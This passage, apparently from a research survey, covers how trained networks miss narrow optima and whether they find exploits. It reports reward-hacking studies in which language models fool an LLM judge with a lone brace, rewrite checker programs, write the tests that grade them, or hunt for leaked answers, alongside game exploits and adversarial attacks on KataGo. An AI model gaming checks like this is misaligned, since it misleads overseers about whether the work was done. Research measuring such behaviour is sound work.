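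This is consistent with smoothness bias, since the network extends the usual answer to contexts that look similar. But the study didn't measure frequencies, and the rarity of the positions alone might explain the result. The study also shows that the network can represent the sharp solution, at least in its intermediate layers. The final layer overrides that solution, but removing the layer's influence in all positions would lower the network's rating by about 600 Elo, because the changes it makes are usually sound. Tree search corrects many of these mistakes if it runs long enough, but on forgotten puzzles it needs more simulations than it would with the move probabilities from one layer earlier.

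### Near misses

Across 100,000 puzzles, the larger Leela network that Miłosz and colleagues studied chose a wrong move in 6,840 of 231,739 positions. In 71% of those, the winning move was its second choice.

Their training by self-play raised puzzle accuracy from 93.9% to 94.9%. It fixed about 1,400 puzzles and broke almost 400 that the network had solved before. How many errors it fixed depended strongly on the probability that the original network had given the right move:

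| Original probability of the right move | Wrong positions | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 390 | none |
| 5% to 15% | 1,345 | about 4% |
| 15% to 30% | 2,897 | 21–22% |
| Above 30% | 2,208 | about 41% |

Before training, the wrong move typically led the right one by only 6.5 percentage points when training went on to fix the error, and by 24 points when it didn't. Learning from sampled rewards can therefore reach a narrow optimum that the network already ranks second, but not one to which it assigns almost no probability.

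Self-play can also make narrow solutions less likely. Miłosz and colleagues measured the probability that the network would find every move of a solution if it drew its moves at random from its own probabilities. They averaged over puzzles with the geometric mean, which counts near-zero probabilities heavily. Without any safeguard, self-play raised this figure from 92% to 99% for mates in one but lowered it from 16% to 1% for mates in five. The trained network had become very confident in single moves, and in long solutions those moves were often wrong. A penalty for abandoning moves that the original network rated highly kept the figure for mates in five at 17%.

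### Training on hard cases

Training on the sharp positions themselves can improve play on them, but it can also weaken the network overall. The version that Miłosz and colleagues trained only on puzzle solutions improved most on the hardest puzzles, those rated 2400 or more. It solved 68.0% of them, compared with 60.0% for the original network and at most 62.7% for the versions trained by self-play. But it also dropped about 260 Elo and lost 730 of 1,000 games against the original network.

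Miłosz and colleagues attribute this to a difference between the puzzles, which always contain a winning move, and the positions the network reaches in its own games, most of which don't. A network trained only on puzzles may learn to look for a winning move in positions that need patient play, though they did not test this directly. Because the network uses the same parameters for every position, training that sharpens the peaks in its scores on puzzles also changes its scores in ordinary positions.

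Even with self-play, gains on sharp positions may not carry over to whole games. The version with the highest puzzle accuracy after self-play, 94.90%, was no stronger than the original network. A better mix of training positions might avoid the loss in playing strength. The chess engine that trained more often on positions where search gave a different result from the network still took those positions from its ordinary games, which is a less drastic way to emphasize hard cases than training on puzzles alone.

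### Larger networks

Larger networks are better at learning fine detail, and Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026) measured how in *Spectral Reach*. They used the split that Cao and colleagues had analysed, between strong components that are learned quickly and weak ones that are learned slowly. Their measure, the spectral position, is a number between 0 and 1. It is near 1 when training is making progress on the strong components and near 0 when the progress comes from the weak ones. They tracked it in language models of several sizes trained on short stories, and in similar networks trained to predict the next pixel of an image.

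The measure fell during training, and it fell further in larger models, so they could keep learning from weak patterns that smaller models could not use. Part of the reason is that a network's internal features change during training. When Nikolaou and colleagues froze those features, progress stalled. This is indirect evidence about sharp solutions, because a weak component is not necessarily a narrow peak.

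The chess results are consistent with this. On the same 10,000 puzzles, the Leela network that Sandmann and colleagues studied, with about 95 million parameters, solved 88.6%, and the 191-million-parameter network that Miłosz and colleagues started from solved 93.5%. The networks also differ in other ways, so size may not account for the whole difference. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in every Leela network they examined, with 10 or 15 layers and widths from 256 to 768. The 191-million-parameter network, before any extra training, still failed 40% of the puzzles rated 2400 or more.

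## Whether trained policies find exploits

Trained networks tend to miss narrow optima, but they have found many exploits, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. If they missed exploits too, that would weaken the arguments for AI catastrophe that assume an optimizer will find any flaw in its objective. Whether training finds a given exploit depends mostly on how many contexts the exploit works in and how often the starting policy tries it by chance.

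### Narrow exploits and rare exploits

An exploit is narrow if only a small fraction of the possible actions trigger it, and rare if it exists in only a small fraction of contexts. Suppose a device in the courier's van records driving time, and typing a certain six-digit code resets the record to zero. This exploit is very narrow, because only one code in a million works, but it isn't rare, because the code works every day. Now suppose the device stops counting whenever the van enters a particular tunnel. This exploit isn't narrow, because any route through the tunnel triggers it, but it is rare if only one round in 10,000 has an address near the tunnel.

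A network that finds the code can easily learn to use it everywhere, because the best answer is the same in every context and smoothness bias favors constant functions. The tunnel is harder to learn because the network has to treat a few rounds differently from thousands of similar ones, which smoothness bias discourages.

An exploit's narrowness is a bigger obstacle for policies that add noise to continuous actions, as in the earlier spike example, than for language models, which can put nearly all their probability on one exact string.

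### One try in a million

A policy that types random codes hits the right one on average once in a million attempts. In a training run of 100 million attempts, it should do so about 100 times, and it will almost certainly do so at least once. If the code worked in only one context out of 10,000, the run would include just 10,000 attempts in that context, and the expected number of discoveries would be 0.01.

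Reward then makes the trick more common, which speeds up further discoveries. Suppose that every 100 rewarded uses double its probability. The first 100 take 100 million attempts, the next 100 take 50 million, the next 25 million, and so on. After 19 doublings, or just under 200 million attempts, the policy uses the trick more than half the time. For most of those attempts, the trick is too rare for anyone to notice. If the starting probability were ten times higher, the process would take a tenth as many attempts.

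In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested this kind of calculation. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and another language model judged whether each answer was correct. One such judge accepted a single opening brace as the correct answer to 63% of problems. Before training, Lyu and colleagues measured how often the model produced each of 14 known tricks and how often the judge accepted them. For each trick, multiplying these two rates by the 256 answers in each training step gives the expected number of rewarded tries per step.

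Without help, the model tried the tricks in only 19 of 174,760 answers. At that rate, there would be fewer than 0.03 rewarded tries per step even if the judge accepted them all, and no trick spread during 300 steps of training. The researchers therefore added the tricks to the model's fine-tuning examples before reinforcement learning, at rates of 0.3% to 4% each. At least one trick then spread in 12 of the 33 main runs with added tricks, meaning its share of test answers rose by at least 5 percentage points.

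The trick with the most expected rewarded tries per step spread first in all 12 runs, while the trick that the judge accepted most often spread first in only 6. No trick with fewer than 1.92 expected rewarded tries per step spread in these runs. The tricks that spread had first collected between 234 and 804 rewards, and the number of steps they needed was roughly inversely proportional to their expected rate of rewarded tries, as in the doubling example. At the unaided model's rate, collecting 234 rewards would take more than 8,000 steps. The runs were too short to show whether the unaided model would eventually have found the tricks.

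An exploit also has to pay better than honest work. The training method compares each answer with seven others to the same problem. If a fraction q of the eight answers earns the reward, each rewarded answer has an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

This is 1.87 when 20% of answers succeed and 0.70 when 64% succeed. Lyu and colleagues saw tricks spread only on hard problems. On easy ones, tricks with up to 9.4 expected rewarded tries per step stayed rare because the model could usually earn the reward by solving the problem.

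### Exploits in games and simulators

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) gave a well-known example of an exploit that took a very long time to find. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, they trained teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a space with boxes, ramps and walls. At each step, the hiders earned a point if no seeker could see any of them and lost one otherwise, while the seekers received the opposite reward. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. The seekers later learned to climb in with ramps, so the hiders learned to drag the ramps away and lock them in place.

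The researchers expected no further strategies, but after 380 million games the seekers learned to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the shelter. The simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, and a box moved with the agent that held it. The exploit takes a precise sequence of actions, but it works in many different layouts. Varying the layouts helped the agents discover new strategies. They reached all six stages of strategy in all three versions of the game with randomly placed walls, but never got past the fourth without the inner walls.

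*AI Finds A Way* (2026), a paper on such cases, distinguishes flaws in the environment, such as this one, from flaws in the reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, deliberately set up nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment and an Atari game, and trained networks whose sizes differed by factors of 100 to 10,000. In five of the nine cases, optimizing the flawed reward lowered the true reward, and in four of those the drop came suddenly at a certain network size.

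In one traffic simulation, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge a car onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones learned to keep the car stopped on the ramp, which kept the average speed high because most of the cars were already on the highway. Stopping is simple and works in nearly any traffic, but the smaller networks did not learn it. The experiments enlarged the policy and the critic together, so we can't tell which of them made the difference.

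Larger networks did not always do worse. In the Atari game, the flawed reward favored staying alive and shooting as little as possible. Larger networks generally flew better and scored more points, which was the true objective. But some agents exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game went on, so the plane survived without doing anything.

### Search and training against the same flawed score

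*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared reinforcement learning with a simple form of search, sampling many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one, when the score is imperfect. Because human judgments are expensive, the researchers used a large reward model, a network that scores answers, as the true score. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments and optimized language models against these imperfect copies.

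They measured how far each method had moved the policy from its starting point by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For sampling, the divergence depends only on the number of answers n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Even choosing the best of 60,000 answers moves the policy only about 10 nats. The true score, set to zero for the starting policy, followed one of two formulas:

- For the best of n answers, it was d(α − βd).
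- For reinforcement learning, it was d(α − β log d).

In both cases, the true score first rises with d and then falls. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the true score under sampling peaks at d = 2.5 and returns to its starting value at d = 5.

At the same divergence, sampling was further along than reinforcement learning in both the initial rise of the true score and its later fall. Reinforcement learning also changes the policy in ways that have little effect on the score, so its slower decline by this measure does not make it safer. For the same gain in the imperfect score, the two methods had much more similar effects on the true score. Reinforcement learning, which amortizes the optimization, initially needed a larger gain in the imperfect score to reach the same true score. Its true score peaked higher but still declined afterward.

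Policy size mattered little in this experiment. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters had almost the same final gap between the imperfect and true scores, whereas larger reward models reduced the decline. The experiment compared only two policy sizes, and both policies were first trained to imitate human answers, unlike the networks in the traffic simulation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons between answers, without a separate reward model.

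### How a rare trick becomes common

A policy's initial probability of trying an exploit often comes from earlier training. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Khalifa, Khan and colleagues gave language models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and a program that checks the solution in another. The models could solve the puzzle, change the puzzle or rewrite the checker, and training rewarded anything that passed the check. Only two of the eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone.

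The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, keeping every solution that passed the check, including the 1.2% that cheated. The models still rarely cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but most of the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models learned to, and two of them cheated in more than 96% of cases in the final test. Llama 3.1-8B never learned to cheat. The cheating also carried over to ordinary programming tasks that the models had not seen in training.

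A model that discovered cheating by itself changed the puzzle's target number to match a sum it could compute, while a model that had seen the cheating examples almost always rewrote the checker.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) is a larger study of 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes. One loophole let the model write the test function that graded its own program. When the model made more attempts per problem, cheating generally reached half of its answers earlier in training, as the discovery calculation predicts. But a model that cheated more often at the start did not always reach that point sooner. This is compatible with the results of Lyu and colleagues, who compared different tricks within the same run, while Deng and colleagues compared runs that also differed in their settings.

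Researchers built a simulator of how rewarding a cheat on one problem can make cheating on others more likely. They fitted it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used it to predict when cheating would take over in a model with 4 billion. The median prediction was off by 11%, compared with 24% for an estimate from five actual runs of the larger model. The simulator could also identify the problems from which cheating spread most strongly. With its help, the researchers designed and selected four orderings of the training problems, which delayed the takeover by 97% on average compared with four standard orderings.

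### Hacking rates in 2025 and 2026

Recent measurements differ so much that no single rate describes current models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested models on tasks that require tools and found exploits in 0% of cases for Claude Opus 4.5 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *SpecBench* (2026) tested agents on two sets of long programming tasks. On one set, three models hacked from about 70% to 84% of the time, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 84%. On the other set, the average was 44%. The loopholes available and the definition of hacking evidently matter as much as the model.

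Comparisons within one family of models are better evidence of the effect of training. DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6% on the tool-use benchmark, while R1-Zero, a version of it trained further by reinforcement learning, had a rate of 13.9%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, calls this comparison suggestive and warns against inferring a general effect of model size from the rates of different models. More computation on a single task can also widen the gap between the measured score and real performance, as happened in *SpecBench* when agents took more steps.

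*BenchShield* (2026) found reward hacking in 314 of 456 recorded agent runs, or 69%. The agents usually did some legitimate work first, so checking only the starting conditions or the final answer would miss the exploit. Counting only successful exploits also undercounts hacking. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation organization METR describes finding hacking by OpenAI's o3 in runs with unusually high scores. When METR then read every run on the affected tasks, it found many more cases, because many attempts had failed.

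Asking a model not to hack does not always help. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports a test in which hacking occurred in 80% of runs with the original prompt and in 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods that the task's designer probably intended.

Models can also find an exploit without any change to their parameters. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with the solution hidden where they could find it and a memory that lasted between games. The models often needed several games to find the hidden solution, but after using it once they almost always used it again. Like shared parameters in training, the memory carried a discovery over to later contexts.

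### A Go program with a blind spot

A strong policy can miss a weakness for a long time, as Go programs show. KataGo, a program trained by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary solely to beat it. Like KataGo, the adversary used a network and tree search, but it learned only from games against a fixed copy of KataGo.

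The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before it. The adversary otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs. Training it took 14% as much computation as training KataGo. A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time.

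Self-play had probably not taught KataGo to defend against this trick because its opponent was a copy of itself, which didn't play that way. The dangerous positions were rare in KataGo's training games, but the adversary faced KataGo in every game and could use the same exploit repeatedly. The adversary could not learn the trick directly against the full-strength program because it would have lost almost every game at first. The researchers instead started it against an early, weaker version of KataGo without search and moved it to stronger versions as it improved.

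KataGo's developers then added positions from the attack to its training, initially in 0.08% of its self-play games. The original adversary soon lost almost every game, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it began to win again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested stronger defenses, including nine rounds in which KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other. These are some of the results:

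| KataGo version | KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 100% |
| Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| Original | 10 million | 72% |
| Retrained, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Retrained, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Retrained, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, against the last adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds, against a new adversary | 512 | 81% |

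The rows use different adversaries and amounts of search, so they do not measure a steady trend. But the attacks generally succeeded less often when KataGo searched more, and in the nine-round experiment each retrained version usually beat the adversaries it had already met. The training did not generalize well to new variants, even though human players find the variants about equally easy to defend against. The new adversary that won 81% of games was trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the version it beat. Replacing KataGo's type of network with a transformer also did not remove the weakness.

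Retraining did make attacks require more compute. Wang and colleagues think that much more retraining could make exploiting KataGo impractical, though the later experiments had not reached that point. A policy's worst play can therefore remain far below its average play long after the average has become superhuman.

### What amortization filters out and what it spreads

Trained policies usually don't learn exploits that appear in too few of their training contexts, or that the starting policy almost never tries. They are more likely to learn such exploits in longer runs, because ten times as many attempts let them find exploits that are ten times less likely. They are also more likely to learn them when fine-tuning data contain examples, as in the arithmetic puzzle, or when easier versions of the task reward partial success, as in the adversary's training against weaker opponents.

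Once a policy has found an exploit that works in many contexts, training spreads it quickly. MIRI describes a case at OpenAI where a reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models trained on it learned to mention them, and their answers became training data for other models, which picked up the same habit. Mentioning goblins isn't dangerous, but any reward flaw that applies to most questions could spread in the same way.

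A direct optimizer, by contrast, can find a rare exploit in the problem at hand, but it has to rediscover it each time unless something stores the result. Agents that reason at length combine the strengths of both, because training can teach them where to look for exploits instead of teaching one particular exploit. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested frontier coding models on hard programming problems after removing the usual ways to see the answer. Nearly every model still tried to obtain the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. Some searched the project's history for the official fix, while others tried to recover deleted files or looked for a newer copy of the program on the computer. The paper interprets this as a shortcut learned in training environments that leaked answers, though it did not observe the training itself. If the interpretation is right, a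 habit that works in many contexts can lead an agent to an exploit that exists in only one.

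## Satisficing, noisy maximization or prediction error

A policy's score alone can't show whether the policy is satisficing, aiming for the best answer and missing, or repeating answers that training left slightly wrong. These three descriptions predict different behavior when the stakes rise, more computation becomes available, a better option appears, or the context is unfamiliar.

### Simon's satisficer

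The idea of settling for a good enough option comes from the economist Herbert Simon. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) objected to the "economic man" of traditional theory, who has to rank every possible outcome and know which outcome each action will produce, or at least the probabilities. He saw no evidence that people make such calculations in any complicated situation. In his simplest alternative, an outcome has the value 1 if it is satisfactory and 0 if it isn't. A person selling a house might regard any price above $15,000 as satisfactory and stop looking once offered one. Simon named this behavior "satisficing" in 1956.

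Satisficing makes the search much shorter. Simon estimated that sixteen moves of a chess game, eight by each player, can be played in about 10²⁴ ways. When he looked only for moves that led to clearly won positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each of two test positions. This kind of search finds a good move, which may not be the best one. Simon also suggested that the threshold for a satisfactory option rises when people easily find such options and falls when they don't.

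One objection is that any seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, even if both are satisfactory. Simon replied that offers may arrive one at a time, so that the seller must accept or refuse each one before seeing the next. He worked out that the best threshold for such a seller is the average price the seller can expect after refusing today's offer. Suppose one offer arrives each day for three days, each equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and the seller must take the last. The third offer averages $15,000, so on the second day the seller should accept anything above that. This gives an average price of $16,250 from the second day on, so the threshold for the first day is $16,250.

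A seller who follows this rule accepts $17,000 on the first day and never learns whether a later offer would have been $19,000. The rule maximizes the expected price, although accepting the first offer looks like satisficing. If all three offers arrived together, a maximizer would take the highest, while a satisficer would take any offer above the threshold.

### What each description predicts

Let V(u) be the value of option u. A satisficer with threshold k accepts any option for which V(u) ≥ k. A common model of a noisy maximizer is the softmax rule, in which

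the probability of choosing u is proportional to exp(V(u)/T)

where the temperature T sets the amount of noise. An amortized predictor outputs whatever answer its parameters produce for the context. It doesn't have to compare V(u) with a threshold or with the value of another option, although some networks may have learned to make comparisons internally.

| Change | Satisficer | Noisy maximizer | Amortized predictor |
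|---|---|---|---|
| All values rise tenfold, and any threshold with them | Same choices | Fewer errors | Same choices, unless the input reveals the stakes |
| More computation for the same problem | Stops when an option passes | Fewer errors | No change in a single pass |
| A better option appears above the threshold | No preference for it | Takes it more often the better it is | Takes it if training rewarded it in similar contexts |
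| An unfamiliar context | Searches until an option passes | No change if its values stay accurate | More errors |

A chess network without search is the simplest case of the predictor. Its only input is the position on the board, so it would play the same move in a casual game and in a world championship. Tree search lets it use extra time to refine its choice, which is why adding search raises its rating so much. With search, the system responds to extra computation as a noisy maximizer does.

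The predictions about stakes can be harder to separate, because training can make a network respond to stakes. Objective-based training weights each error by how much it lowers the score. Suppose a network can learn only one of two equally common contexts exactly, and a mistake lowers the score by 10 points in one and 1 point in the other. Learning the 10-point context gives the lowest loss. Across its training contexts, such a network makes fewer errors where more is at stake, as a noisy maximizer would. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to change the stakes after training.

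Unfamiliar contexts give clearer evidence of prediction error. The chess network of Mészáros and colleagues disagreed with Stockfish in unusual positions and also made illegal moves. Noisy choice between nearly equal moves might explain some of the disagreements, but it can't explain the illegal moves. The AlphaZero agents of Neumann and Gros also made worse predictions in rare positions, many of which were easy for a solver.

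### Three actions worth 10, 9.9 and 2

Suppose a softmax chooser with temperature 0.1 has three actions, worth 10, 9.9 and 2. Relative to the best action, the second has weight exp(−1), or 0.37, and the third has weight exp(−80), which is practically zero. The chooser therefore takes the best action with probability 1/1.37, or 0.73, and the second with probability 0.27.

If we multiply all three values by ten and keep the temperature fixed, the gap between the top two actions grows from 0.1 to 1, and the weight of the second falls to exp(−10), or 0.000045. The chooser then misses the best action about once in 22,000 choices. This change raises the stakes. Counting the same money in dimes instead of dollars would also multiply the temperature by ten, so the probabilities would stay the same.

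A satisficer with a threshold of 9 accepts either of the top two actions. If its threshold rises to 90 along with the values, it still accepts only those two. If the threshold stays at 9, it also accepts the action now worth 20.

Finally, take a network that has learned, for whatever reason, to choose the best action 73% of the time and the second 27% of the time in this context. At the original stakes, nobody could tell its choices from those of the softmax chooser. The average losses differ only after the values change:

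| Chooser | Loss with values 10, 9.9 and 2 | Loss with values 100, 99 and 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, temperature 0.1 | 0.027 | 0.00005 |
| Satisficer, random choice above the threshold | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Network with fixed probabilities | 0.027 | 0.27 |

The descriptions also differ in how often they allow large errors. The softmax chooser takes the action worth 2 about once in 10³⁵ choices, and the satisficer never takes it. Neither limit applies to a trained network. If it took the action worth 2 in one context out of a hundred and the best action in the rest, its average loss would be 0.08, not much more than the satisficer's 0.05. KataGo's blind spot in Go was a rare but large error of this kind.

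### When a cheap answer is the best one

Psychologists have a reason to call some shortfalls rational. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best rule for making a decision as the one that maximizes

expected value of the result − expected cost of the computation

The cost includes the time and attention that the person could have given to other decisions. In one of Lieder and Griffiths's examples, a person wants to win at least $5 and can choose among seven gambles. If every possible payoff of the second gamble lies between $5.50 and $9.75, the person may take it without looking at the remaining five. They also cite a proof by Caplin and colleagues that satisficing with an adjustable threshold is optimal in some problems where information is costly.

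In the example with three actions, suppose a glance finds the action worth 9.9 with no effort, and a careful comparison finds the one worth 10 but takes effort equivalent to a loss of 0.5. The glance is better, by 9.9 to 9.5. If the actions were worth ten times as much and the effort were unchanged, the careful comparison would be better, by 99.5 to 99. A resource-rational person would look like a satisficer when the stakes are low and like a maximizer when they are high.

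This depends on the effort of thinking staying the same, which it sometimes doesn't. Lieder and Griffiths discuss the finding that when people and other animals choose repeatedly between two uncertain actions, they tend to pick each about as often as it is rewarded. Suppose that exactly one of two levers pays in each round, the left one 70% of the time. Always pulling the left lever wins 70% of rounds, while matching the frequencies wins only 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. Someone who can draw on experience only by imagining a single round, and then pulls the lever that paid in it, will match the frequencies exactly. Imagining three rounds and following the majority wins 61%.

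Suppose each round takes 20 seconds, plus one second for each imagined round. Guessing wins 1.50 rounds a minute, imagining one round wins 1.66 and imagining three wins 1.60, so imagining one is best. Multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change this, because the time spent on extra imagining could have gone to rounds that are now worth ten times as much. A test for noisy maximization therefore has to raise the stakes of some decisions but not others.

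Gershman and Goodman, whose experiments showed people reusing earlier answers, point out that storing every answer may take too much memory. They suggest storing frequent answers before rare ones, and leaving out complex answers that can be put together from simpler stored ones. A network is similarly limited by its number of parameters, and the AlphaZero agents that learned common positions best were using their capacity roughly as Gershman and Goodman suggest.

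The same reasoning can weigh a language model's shortfall in accuracy against the computation needed to reduce it. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* compares two 4-billion-parameter models that answer questions about images. DatologyAI trained one of them on short, correct examples. It wrote about 30 tokens per answer, was right 69.1% of the time, and used 0.41 trillion operations per correct answer. The other, Qwen3.5-4B, reasoned at length. It wrote 1,284 tokens per answer, was right 70.4% of the time, and used 14.58 trillion operations per correct answer. From these averages, each additional correct answer from Qwen3.5-4B takes roughly 770 trillion more operations. If a correct answer is worth less than that much computation, the model that gives short answers is the better choice.

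### Who bears the cost and who decides to stop

In that comparison, a person weighs the extra accuracy against the extra computation and picks a model. The network that writes 30 tokens hasn't evaluated whether another 1,250 would be worth the computation. Its training took most of the computation, and each pass through it takes the same amount whichever answer comes out. This is the main objection to calling an amortized policy a satisficer. Simon's house seller could wait for another offer but stops because the one in hand is good enough. A policy network that outputs an action worth 9.9 usually hasn't searched until it found an acceptable action.

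Lieder and Griffiths have a partial answer. They think that evolution, learning and cognitive development have mostly solved the trade-off between accuracy and effort beforehand, leaving people with simple rules that work well, since working it out while deciding would itself take a great deal of effort. A chess master who moves at a glance is then in much the same position as the network. On this view, the resource-rational account explains why a system has its rule, but not whether the system wants more than the rule delivers.

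The account fits network training only loosely. Lieder and Griffiths build on bounded optimality, a standard from AI research. A program is bounded-optimal for a given machine if no other program the machine could run would do better. Training searches for such a program on a fixed network, but it can stop at a local optimum, so part of the amortization gap may be a failure to meet the standard. Also, the amount of computation per answer is usually set by designers when they choose the size of the network, not by training.

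Models that reason in writing, by contrast, choose when to stop, because they end the text by producing a marker. Suppose training gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts 0.01 points for every 1,000 tokens. Writing another 1,000 tokens improves the expected score only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than one percentage point, and a well-trained model would learn to stop at about the point where it no longer does. Its behavior would come close to satisficing on effort. But it would have learned a single trade-off between accuracy and length. It would stop at the same place on a question whose answer is worth ten times as much, unless the prompt revealed the difference and training had taught the model to respond to it. Companies often let the user decide how much effort the model spends. According to DatologyAI, moving OpenAI's reasoning-effort setting from medium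 to high makes answers about 1.6 times as long.

### Rewards with a pass mark

Training can produce a real threshold if the reward contains one. A common reward for programming tasks is 1 point if the program passes all the tests and 0 if it doesn't, which has the same form as Simon's two-valued function. If the tests don't measure speed, a program that runs in ten milliseconds and one that takes a second both earn the point. A policy that maximizes this reward satisfices on speed, because the faster program earns no extra reward.

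For the same reason, the chess network of Ruoss and colleagues did not favor quick wins over slow ones, since its training labels gave every forced mate the same value.

When several answers pass, which one the policy ends up with depends largely on the starting probabilities. Suppose a policy writes a clumsy program that passes with probability 0.6, an elegant one that also passes with probability 0.1, and failing programs the rest of the time. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the average reward is 0.7, so both passing programs have an advantage of 0.3. A softmax policy-gradient update multiplies the advantage by the probability, which gives 0.18 for the clumsy program and 0.03 for the elegant one. The policy moves towards the passing answer it already gave most often, much as the house seller takes the first acceptable offer. This fits a training run by Hong and colleagues,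 in which the most likely correct solutions became more common and the least likely ones rarer.

The indifference disappears if an answer might fail. Suppose the pass mark is 9 and the quality of the result is normally distributed around the level the policy aims at, with a standard deviation of 1. A policy that aims at 9 passes half the time. It passes 84% of the time if it aims at 10, 98% at 11, and 99.9% at 12. The gain from aiming higher shrinks quickly but never reaches zero, so a safety margin still increases the expected reward.

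Below the pass mark, the same reward encourages gambling. A guaranteed quality of 8.9 earns nothing, while a gamble with a 10% chance of 9 and a 90% chance of 0 earns 0.1 points on average. Someone who wanted decent quality would take the 8.9. A pass mark therefore makes a policy indifferent between results that are sure to pass, but the policy still tries to maximize its chance of passing.

### Errors on easy questions

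Few tests of current models are designed to separate these descriptions, but some measure whether errors are consistent. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, and given four tries they solved every family. On a stricter measure, which requires a model to get all four variants right on all four tries, the five models averaged 85.8%.

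The stricter measure requires all 16 answers in a family to be right. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would pass only 61% of families, and its errors would be spread over about 50 of the 136. With 85.8% passed, the errors are concentrated in about 19. A predictor that is weak in some contexts would be expected to produce this kind of clustering. The same models could solve every family in four tries, so the errors don't reflect fixed inabilities. On the difficult questions, the right answer seems to be highly probable but not certain.

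Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 31% involved misjudging a position, direction or path in an image and 23% involved miscounting objects. Longer reasoning helped far less with these questions than with text questions. If the models had failed only because they stopped reasoning too soon, longer reasoning should have helped with both. More likely, the network misread the image, and further reasoning didn't correct the error.

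Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong in four tries, and they wrote the variants around those questions. The error rates therefore don't apply to easy questions in general.

Other repeated tests show more persistent errors. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested AI agents three times on each of 226 questions about land changes in satellite images. Claude Opus 5.5 was right all three times on 193 questions, right once or twice on 13, and wrong every time on 20. Its average error rate was about 11%. If its errors had been independent and equally likely on every question, we would expect it to miss fewer than one question all three times. Noise that varies from try to try can't explain the 20, though some of those questions may have been ambiguous. The weaker GPT-6 Luna had mixed results on 100 questions.

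Better models seem to reduce inconsistent errors most. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested methods for finding the root cause of a failure, running each three times. Replacing the model Luna with the stronger Sol raised the share of cases solved at least once by only 2 to 7 percentage points, but the share solved in some runs and not in others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%. A method that answered in one go, without looking anything up, failed all three runs on 26% of the cases, compared with 14% to 16% for two agents that could investigate. So the one-shot method's extra misses were mostly consistent, and the chance to gather more information removed many of them.

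These tests tell us a lot about a model's errors but almost nothing about its aims. Most of the questions have one right answer, so a satisficer has no slightly worse answer to accept. The questions also count equally, so a noisy maximizer has no reason to take more care over some than others. A model that was right 97% of the time could be satisficing, maximizing noisily or making prediction errors.

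A better test would use tasks with degrees of quality, such as planning a delivery round. The researcher would tell the model that some rounds matter much more than others, keep the amount of reasoning fixed, and check whether the shortfall shrinks on the important ones. Even a clear effect would leave some doubt, because people write more carefully about important matters. A language model trained on their text might give more careful answers to prompts that mention high stakes only because it predicts that careful answers follow such prompts.

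## Whether amortization makes dangerous optimization less likely

In his 2022 essay for Conjecture, *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*, Beren Millidge argued that trained networks are probably safer than the machines in the classic arguments for AI catastrophe, because most networks don't search for the best action while they run. Most of his critics accepted that direct and amortized optimizers differ but disputed what he concluded from it.

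### Millidge's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Almost all modern machine learning is amortized.
2. The behavior of an amortized system stays close to what its training data support.
3. More computation makes the system fit those data better and doesn't push it towards extremes.
4. Such systems are therefore likely to be much safer than planners of unbounded power, and the choice of data matters as well as the choice of reward.

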